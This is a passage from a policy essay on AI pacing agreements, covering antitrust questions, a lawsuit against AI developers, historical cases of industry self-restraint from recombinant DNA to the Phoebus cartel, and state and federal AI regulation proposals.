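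OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint safety evaluation in 2025, but they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust regulators may have kept them from sharing unreleased ones. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies have more room to work together than the debate about antitrust exemptions implies.

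Trump's signature does not settle whether the Accord complies with antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved, because only Congress could give them immunity.

### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The exemption would give companies much more power than the waiver, because they could decide together how soon everyone else could buy a better product, rather than just compare what they know about a danger.

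Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Department of Justice. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that the regulations would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let established companies stop competing with each other. Godoy notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026) that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion. The administration has made a similar charge of "moat-digging", which means building lasting protection against competitors.

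An agreement to slow down would not by itself protect the leading companies from competition, because companies outside it could keep going and catch up. This is one of Anthropic's own worries about a slowdown by only some developers. Ferguson's objection is stronger when regulation binds newcomers too. Everyone would then have to move at the speed the leaders had chosen, and the leaders would probably stay ahead.

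Ferguson does not seem to oppose all guidance on cooperation. He dissented in December 2024 when the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. Felstead would like the agencies to issue new guidelines that cover AI safety. He would also amend the joint research law to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, if the process were transparent, temporary and open to review, but he opposes a general exemption.

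Many antitrust experts appear to agree. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists from across the political spectrum. Most of them opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick business review letters. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that courts could weigh safety against competition after the *Professional Engineers* ruling. The Chamber does not say how many people were on each side.

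In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Congress has shown some interest in a narrow antitrust exemption. Senators secured one in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Senator Josh Hawley said in September that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. An exemption was still a proposal in mid-November, when the Chamber published its survey.

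In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in federal court in Northern California on 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions ask the court to rule that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) already have an illegal agreement. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they say will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly. They object to competitors deciding together to slow down, but accept that each company may do so on its own and that companies may lobby for regulation or an exemption.

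The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

The weakness in the case is its evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because competitors may behave alike for separate reasons. Executives who publicly support an idea may simply believe in it. Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work is better evidence, but that work could have been safety research that the law allows. It would also be hard to prove that companies had agreed to a pace that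 nobody had defined. Press reports have not yet mentioned a ruling.

The suit may affect the companies even if it fails, because it gives their lawyers a concrete reason to advise against further talks. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that this would make AI safer. He thinks private agreements among profit-seeking companies are the wrong way to control a technology that could kill everyone.

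### Who should set the pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar objection without relying on antitrust law. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company. He does not trust an industry to design its own rules, whatever its leaders intend.

Karpf particularly doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors inside banks, but the law requires banks to admit supervisors. An evaluator at Anthropic would work next to people with similar skills who might earn five times as much, and would eventually apply for one of their jobs. A better salary would not solve the problem if it came from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on the energy company Enron. He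 also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names as an example, has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke.

Amodei partly answers Karpf's argument by calling for governments to require embedded evaluators at the other developers. Evaluators can also be useful without the power to stop anything. For example, METR investigated the OpenAI breach, and Amodei uses its findings in his case for slowing down. Still, Karpf's argument applies to Anthropic's arrangement while it remains voluntary, because an evaluator who can lose access by displeasing the company is in a poor position to report that it has broken its commitments.

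Some proposals would have someone other than the companies set the pace of AI development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both developers and national governments. Karpf points to the FTC, which its former chair Lina Khan says could do much more under existing law. Amodei himself turned to legislation in November, proposing a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, as Parekh describes in *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026).

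### Who gains power, and who is left outside

The leading developers would gain the most from an agreement on pace. They would have an unusual kind of market power, because they would control how quickly products improve instead of controlling prices.

The increase in concentration depends on how many developers join. Lehane named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies that were already working together. By Epoch AI's estimates, these three account for 73 percent of the compute used by five frontier developers. If they set their pace together, they would act as one firm for that decision, and the HHI would rise from about 2,220 to about 5,730. This is an upper limit on the effect, because the three would still compete on price and much else. An agreement only to share safety research would raise the HHI far less.

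Officials would gain legal authority if companies needed their permission to cooperate. They could decide which conversations to allow and whom to invite, and could threaten to withdraw permission from a company that displeased them. Outside evaluators would gain information that the public lacks, and might eventually influence which models a company could release.

The Accord gives some idea of who such an agreement would leave out. Its signatories include Nvidia, which earns more when developers buy more chips, but no smaller developers, Chinese companies or consumer representatives. The more than a thousand employees who called for the means to slow down are not represented either. A small developer might have to follow standards that its largest competitors wrote, while a Chinese company could ignore them.

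The courts are currently the main outside check. The *Buist* plaintiffs don't need an official's permission to sue, and they can demand the companies' internal documents if the case goes far enough. A broad exemption would remove much of this check just as the companies gained more collective power. A narrow exemption could preserve part of the check by requiring the companies to publish their agreements and allowing outsiders to challenge them in court.

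A voluntary agreement is easy to undo because any company can leave, but that also makes it a weak protection against a race. An exemption would be harder to reverse if Congress had to repeal it, which is why one of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance that agencies can amend or withdraw. Congress could also set an expiry date, but the companies would keep what they had learned about one another's models and plans, and could use it to predict each other's moves long after the exemption ended.

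## What earlier industry agreements did

Competitors in other fields have agreed to hold back before. Sometimes they gave up something of their own for the public's benefit, and sometimes they mainly protected themselves and harmed the public. It is hard to tell which happened from an agreement's stated purpose, because members nearly always claim to be acting for safety, quality or decency. It is more useful to ask who checked on the members, what happened to one that cheated, and who ended up worse off.

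### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist warned Berg that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene, and the laboratory dropped the experiment. But by the summer of 1973 other researchers had moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*.

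In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Nobody could punish a scientist who carried on, yet Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the pause was "universally observed". Both had helped organise the scientists' response, so they were judging their own work, but the National Library of Medicine gives the same account in *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

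Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to resume the work. They concluded that most of it should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and showers on the way out. A few experiments still had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

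The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. It paid for the vast majority of the work and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them. Because Congress never passed a law, the NIH could easily relax its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from millions of experiments, but nobody can say whether the guidelines prevented an accident.

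The scientists' agreement worked less well once there was money to be made. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter calling for the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) also describes a breach of the NIH guidelines in 1977, when a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists kept working with the clones after discovering the mistake and only later destroyed them. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided the guidelines by building an artificial insulin gene, which they did not cover.

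Private companies did not depend on federal grants, so the NIH guidelines did not bind them. Some local governments set their own rules. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and asked a board of residents to recommend rules, which were stricter than the NIH's. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), biotechnology companies came to welcome such rules because the rules made it safer to invest in a laboratory. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had such rules.

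The scientists gave up some research time but kept control of the agenda. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at MIT who wanted to discuss who would benefit from genetic engineering and who would bear its risks, but left him out. They also excluded military uses and genetic changes to humans. Berg and Singer say there was too little time and these applications were too speculative.

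An agreement among AI developers would lack the NIH's main means of enforcement, which was withholding research funding. Frontier developers get their money from customers and investors, so they are more like the biotechnology companies that the guidelines did not bind.

### Nuclear inspectors from other companies

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident said that meeting legal requirements was not enough and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. The power companies responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

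*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, explains that INPO sent teams to evaluate each plant about every 17 months. The teams included staff from other power companies and applied standards above the legal minimum. INPO had no legal authority and relied on pressure from other members. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO could take its complaints to a company's board, and its pressure could lead to new executives or even a shutdown.

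INPO sent its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the power companies sponsored, and a plant's rating affected what it paid for insurance. A badly run plant could therefore cost its owner money even if it had not had an accident.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, argues that this self-regulation was surprisingly successful. The book draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. Its title refers to the companies' dependence on one another. Another accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had reason to worry about the worst-run plant. Power companies then also mostly served separate regions, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a careless neighbour, as an AI developer might.

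Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO found problems there in a December 1984 evaluation, according to one of its letters. A year later, it found that performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running for more than two years after the 1984 evaluation, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, ordered it to shut down on 31 March 1987.

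The public also lost some information. INPO kept its reports confidential, arguing that plant staff would be less candid if outsiders could read them. The GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC also cut back one type of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing something similar. But the NRC still carried out thousands of inspections every year, and the GAO found no evidence that it was relying on INPO's instead.

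The American oil industry had no equivalent of INPO. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while also lobbying against regulation, and the government adopted many of those standards as law. Industry representatives told the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster that the standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that the commission suggested the industry create a body like INPO, but only "as a supplement to government oversight".

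### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in 1989 because the public distrusted the industry. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the Chemical Manufacturers Association drew up the programme around the time Congress was considering a law on chemical accidents. Every member had to take part, but nobody outside a company checked whether it was following the programme's codes, and the association did not punish companies that failed to.

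In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They compared members with non-members in a sample of about 1,500 chemical companies, adjusting for plant size and products. Members were reducing their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

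*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses some possible reasons. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a programme's good reputation, so they may be the keenest to join. Once they are members, they can benefit from that reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. The fine $F$ from the previous section was zero, so the chance of a breach being noticed hardly mattered.

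The study shows that membership in the association was a poor guide to which companies were improving fastest, so people who relied on it, including those who lived near the plants, could have been misled. It does not prove that joining made companies clean up more slowly, because companies chose whether to join and members may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The programme did not stop Congress from eventually passing a law that made much the same kind of accident planning mandatory.

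### The carmakers' agreement on pollution equipment

The closest precedent for an agreement to slow a technology comes from the car industry. In 1955 carmakers agreed to license their patents on pollution-reducing devices to one another. By the 1960s exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of American air pollution, according to Time's *Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on such devices.

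The Justice Department came to believe that automakers had cooperated to delay pollution-control devices. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), it sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, and named seven smaller manufacturers as co-conspirators. It accused them of eliminating competition in developing, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

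Sharing patents can spread a good device quickly, but it can also remove the reward for inventing one, because competitors get the invention too. No company then needs to fear that another will bring out a cleaner car first. The agreement can hold without inspectors or fines, since companies have little to gain by breaking it.

A common position also makes it harder for a regulator to learn what is possible. The regulator can require all carmakers to fit a device once one of them shows that it works, but when they all say it can't be done, the regulator has no one else in the industry to ask.

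The companies settled in October 1969 without a trial or any finding that they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, as Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) explains. Some of the prohibited conduct sounds harmless, and AI developers now want to do something similar with their safety research.

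If the accusation was true, it was people who breathed dirtier air for longer who were harmed, but no court established how much longer. In a later private case, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs conceded that proof of a specific delay was not at issue.

The government accused carmakers of delaying the safeguard, whereas an AI pause would delay the dangerous product. The carmakers' case more closely resembles an agreement among AI developers on which safeguards to adopt. Developers could agree not to introduce an expensive protection until all of them were ready, and then tell regulators that it was not yet practical.

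### Light bulbs and horror comics

In December 1924 the world's leading light-bulb manufacturers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, met in Geneva and formed the Phoebus cartel. They divided the world market and limited the life of a household bulb to 1,000 hours. Bulbs had previously lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours according to Electronic Design (2014), or at least 2,500 according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel*.

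Making a product worse is normally a risky way to increase sales. Conversable Economist's *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence* (2014) points out that markets usually offer a range of qualities, so customers who want a better product can buy one elsewhere. The Phoebus cartel removed that option by including nearly all the large manufacturers. Markus Krajewski, a historian who studied its records, found that the cartel required factories to send samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and fined them if their bulbs lasted too long.

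The members defended the limit as a trade-off, because a filament that burns hotter gives more light for the same electricity but wears out sooner. This defense has some merit, and Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel* notes that British regulators and some independent engineers also saw benefits in shorter-lived bulbs. But manufacturers could have sold both kinds and let customers choose. They also raised prices without fear of competition, which had nothing to do with efficiency. The arrangement lasted until the Second World War prevented the members from coordinating.

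The American comics industry had a more respectable aim. In 1954 a Senate committee held televised hearings on whether comic books encouraged juvenile delinquency. Paul Gravett's *Seal of Approval* explains that federal legislation would have violated the freedom of the press. The publishers still feared for their business, so they adopted their own code that October. An administrator enforced it, and approved comics carried a seal on the cover.

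The Comics Code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and prohibited vampires, ghouls and werewolves. According to ComicsAlliance, it also prohibited showing officials and respected institutions in ways that would "create disrespect for established authority". These rules hurt EC Comics most, because its publisher, William Gaines, specialised in horror and crime. Gaines had tried to persuade the other publishers to fight regulation together, but nearly all of them accepted the Code or closed.

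Distributors were already refusing to carry EC's comics. Gaines dropped the horror and crime titles and replaced them with what he called a "clean, clean line", at a loss of $250,000 a year, according to Comics Forum's *Operation Clean Up* (2013). He still had trouble with the Code's administrator, Charles Murphy. Accounts of their last dispute differ, but EC's business manager said Murphy rejected a story about robots because he believed, on religious grounds, that only humans could think.

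Gaines left the publishers' association in October 1955 and closed his comics, keeping only *Mad*, which he published as a magazine outside the Code. Amy Kiste Nyberg, who wrote a history of the Code, says it helped put several other publishers out of business, although distribution problems and competition from television also hurt them. The Code lasted until 2011.

### What separated restraint from protection

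| Agreement | Who checked the members | Cost of breaking it | Who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Other scientists, then the NIH | Loss of federal grants, from 1976 | Researchers, through delay; critics whom the organisers left out |
| INPO | INPO staff and other power companies | Dearer insurance, pressure on executives | Power companies, through higher standards; the public, through secrecy |
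| Responsible Care | Nobody outside the company | None | Anyone who trusted the badge |
| Carmakers | No known inspectors | None known | People breathing exhaust fumes, if the charge was true |
| Phoebus | The cartel's laboratory | Fines | People who bought bulbs |
| Comics Code | The Code's administrator | No seal, and trouble with distributors | EC, other publishers and their readers |

Inspection and penalties helped agreements hold, whether or not those agreements served the public. Phoebus used both and probably had the most precise enforcement of the six. Embedded evaluators and fines would similarly make an AI agreement harder to break, but they would not improve its terms.

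Whether and how the members profited is more revealing. Biologists gave up months of research, and power companies paid for improvements that the law did not require, but Phoebus members sold more bulbs by agreeing to make them burn out sooner. Profit alone does not make an agreement bad, since the power companies also gained by avoiding another accident. But the power companies gained only if their plants became safer, whereas Phoebus members gained at their customers' expense.

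The government was involved in most of these cases, so its involvement mattered less than whether officials could act on their own authority. The NRC could close a plant that INPO had failed to improve, and the NIH could stop a grant. The Senate committee frightened the comics publishers, but Congress could not regulate comics. No public body reviewed the administrator's decisions, so Gaines could not appeal to anyone outside the industry. A regulator can also come to serve the companies it oversees, but outsiders can at least complain to it.

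The agreements also treated newcomers differently. The scientists at Asilomar agreed to make safer strains of bacteria freely available to all researchers, which made it easier for others to follow the rules. Phoebus members divided territories among themselves. A new comics publisher could join the association, but its work then had to comply with a code that its established competitors had written.

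Six cases are too few to show how much each of these features matters, especially as several tend to occur together. The cases are also famous because they ended in striking ways, and agreements that quietly lapsed left less of a record. Only the research on Responsible Care compared members with similar companies outside the agreement. The NRC was tightening its own rules when INPO began work, so nobody can be sure how much either contributed to the improvement in nuclear safety.

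A joint slowdown in AI would partly resemble both INPO and Phoebus. The leading developers would give up revenue from better models, and they would all suffer if one of them caused a disaster. But they could save billions on computing and sell their existing models for longer without fear that a rival would overtake them. Whether the slowdown was restraint or self-protection would depend partly on how they used the extra time, which outsiders could judge only with access to their safety work.

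## State regulation: the case for it and who gains authority

The main argument for state regulation of AI is that a government can bind a developer that would rather keep racing, whereas a company can refuse to join a voluntary agreement it dislikes. In nuclear power, the industry's own oversight body, INPO, could press the owner of Peach Bottom to run the plant better, but the government regulator, the NRC, could close it.

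In the payoff table for companies A and B, breaking a promise carries no fine, but a government could impose one. It could also catch more breaches by sending inspectors whom the companies have no right to turn away. Companies that slowed down because a statute required it would also face little antitrust risk.

The public has more control over a regulator than over a pact between companies, because voters can replace the legislators who wrote the law and courts can overturn the regulator's decisions. Americans seem to want some authority of this kind. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of respondents wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" is vague, so we can infer little from the poll about how strong a regulator people would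 accept.

Regulators also know less than the companies do. Amodei concedes this, and says Anthropic has had similar trouble with its own safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, 95 percent of the effort can go to matters that turn out to be trivial, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A law is also much harder to amend than a company's policy.

How serious these problems are depends on how much power the state takes. At the mildest, it makes developers publish their safety plans and report accidents. It can go further and require each model to be tested, or let officials block a release or a training run. At the extreme, it can run a single national project itself.

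### The rules and proposals

| Rule | Models or companies covered | What officials can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations; strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
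| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models presumed risky above $10^{25}$ operations | Evaluate, restrict or recall a model; fine up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Amodei's June 2026 proposal | Models above $10^{25}$ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Block or reverse a release; penalties tied to worldwide revenue | Government, after outside testing |
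| Warner's Senate bill, blocked in September 2026 | Frontier developers | Set binding standards; examine models 45 days before release | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |

The operations are the individual calculations a computer performs to train a model. Legislators use them as a threshold because a developer can estimate the total before there is a finished model to test. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would pass $10^{25}$ operations in about three days and $10^{26}$ in about a month. Google DeepMind probably has at least ten times that many chips, so these thresholds cover all the leading developers. The revenue tests are meant to spare smaller companies, though they may still bear compliance costs indirectly.

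SB 53 is a disclosure law and gives officials no power to stop a release. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

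Under both state laws, the company writes most of the promises that the state then enforces, so it can limit its obligations by promising little. Because legislation increasingly relies on companies' safety frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. The penalties are also small relative to company revenue. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in revenue at a rate of $1 million every five minutes.

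The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to run its own evaluations. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would cost a company about eleven days' revenue. The EU can intervene, but it does not require developers to get a licence before putting a model on sale. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

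### Amodei's two proposals

In June, Amodei argued that publishing safety plans was no longer enough, and proposed treating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. A qualified third party, either a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation, would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable.

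Anthropic's detailed version of Amodei's proposal would make fines rise with repeated violations. Amodei and Anthropic support letting Congress override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as their proposal, and only on the subjects it covers.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, went further, with five principles for legislation:

1. Developers would assess the risks of their models. Parekh explains that this would cover models still in training or in use only inside the company, because those can also malfunction or be stolen.
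2. Agencies, or third parties they license, would test and audit models. The government could block a training run as well as a release.
3. Frontier developers would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself too quickly. A new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build the next one.
5. To pace the frontier, an agency would hold back any model whose capabilities had outrun its safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power because it rewards a company for making its models safer.

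Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait about six. As Parekh notes, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26. Amodei doesn't want to give up much speed until the law makes his competitors do the same, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model from existing even when it posed no imminent danger. The agency would need a definition of "too capable" that a court could apply. Leicht had warned earlier in November that if nobody worked out how to enforce pacing, policymakers would adopt a flawed method. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, but specified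 no government role or means of enforcement.

### The bill that stopped in the Senate

On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) explains that the bill would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

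Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill by objecting. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any senator can deny (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the result doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act had failed the same way in September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

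Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". But he also wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws. Overriding those laws would remove some of the other regulators who might notice if the federal one failed.

Other members of Congress have proposed similar bargains. A Senate draft would have overridden state laws while letting the federal government stop releases (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under the same plan, developers would have owed a duty of care, and the commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would set national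 standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Nothing passed before the midterm elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a separate bill were at a standstill. Warner promised to keep trying. The Democrats then won both chambers, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broader bill for the Congress that meets in January 2027. It will need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

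### When the executive acts alone

While Congress argues, the president and federal departments can use powers they already have. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and ruled out mandatory licences. Mills also reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that month requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. Such a letter can bind one company without the public consultation that comes before most regulations.

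Secrecy makes such powers harder to check, because nobody outside the government can easily tell whether officials are applying a secret rule fairly. In October, Democrats in Congress were pressing the White House over an AI framework that it had still not published (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows how a government can use one kind of power to gain another. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Within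 hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued, and the courts acted as a partial check. In March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under a different law while it considered the case.

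The Pentagon made a serious argument that the law should decide what soldiers may do, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations. Someone who fears corporate power might agree. But the Pentagon could only pressure Anthropic; it could not stop the company from selling to everyone else. If officials could also have delayed the next Claude model on safety grounds, Anthropic would have had much more to lose by refusing.

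### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already put a dangerous technology under a single civilian authority. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to take over from the Manhattan Project. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. The AEC had a near-monopoly, since it owned the country's fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it, and made the country's nuclear weapons. It also controlled information about weapons and fissile material, which was secret from the moment someone created it unless the AEC released it.

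In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It expected the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote the new industry and to protect the public from it. Two years later a company asked to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own expert committee doubted that anyone yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC at first withheld the committee's report, and it granted the construction permit anyway. Trade unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

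Congress was supposed to supervise the AEC through its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but most of the committee's members were as keen on reactors as the AEC was. The courts eventually became stricter. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. AEC* (1971), an appeals court ruled that the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new NRC and its research and weapons work to another agency.

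No commercial reactor accident killed a member of the American public under the AEC, so combining the two jobs did not lead to the disaster that critics feared. Its weapons tests in Nevada did clearer harm. The AEC made the bombs, measured the fallout and classified the results, so nobody was in a position to contradict it when it told people living downwind that the fallout was not dangerous. In 1990 Congress apologised and set up a compensation fund.

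The AEC case also offers some evidence that a central authority can be undone. Congress loosened the monopoly after eight years and broke up the agency after twenty-eight. But the AEC needed thousands of workers, and the country still had free elections and independent courts. AI might weaken those conditions before anyone tried to undo a central AI authority.

### One Western project

Some people think a single project should develop the most capable AI, an arrangement that would repeat the AEC's monopoly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have to take charge, because start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies and should not control such powerful weapons. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

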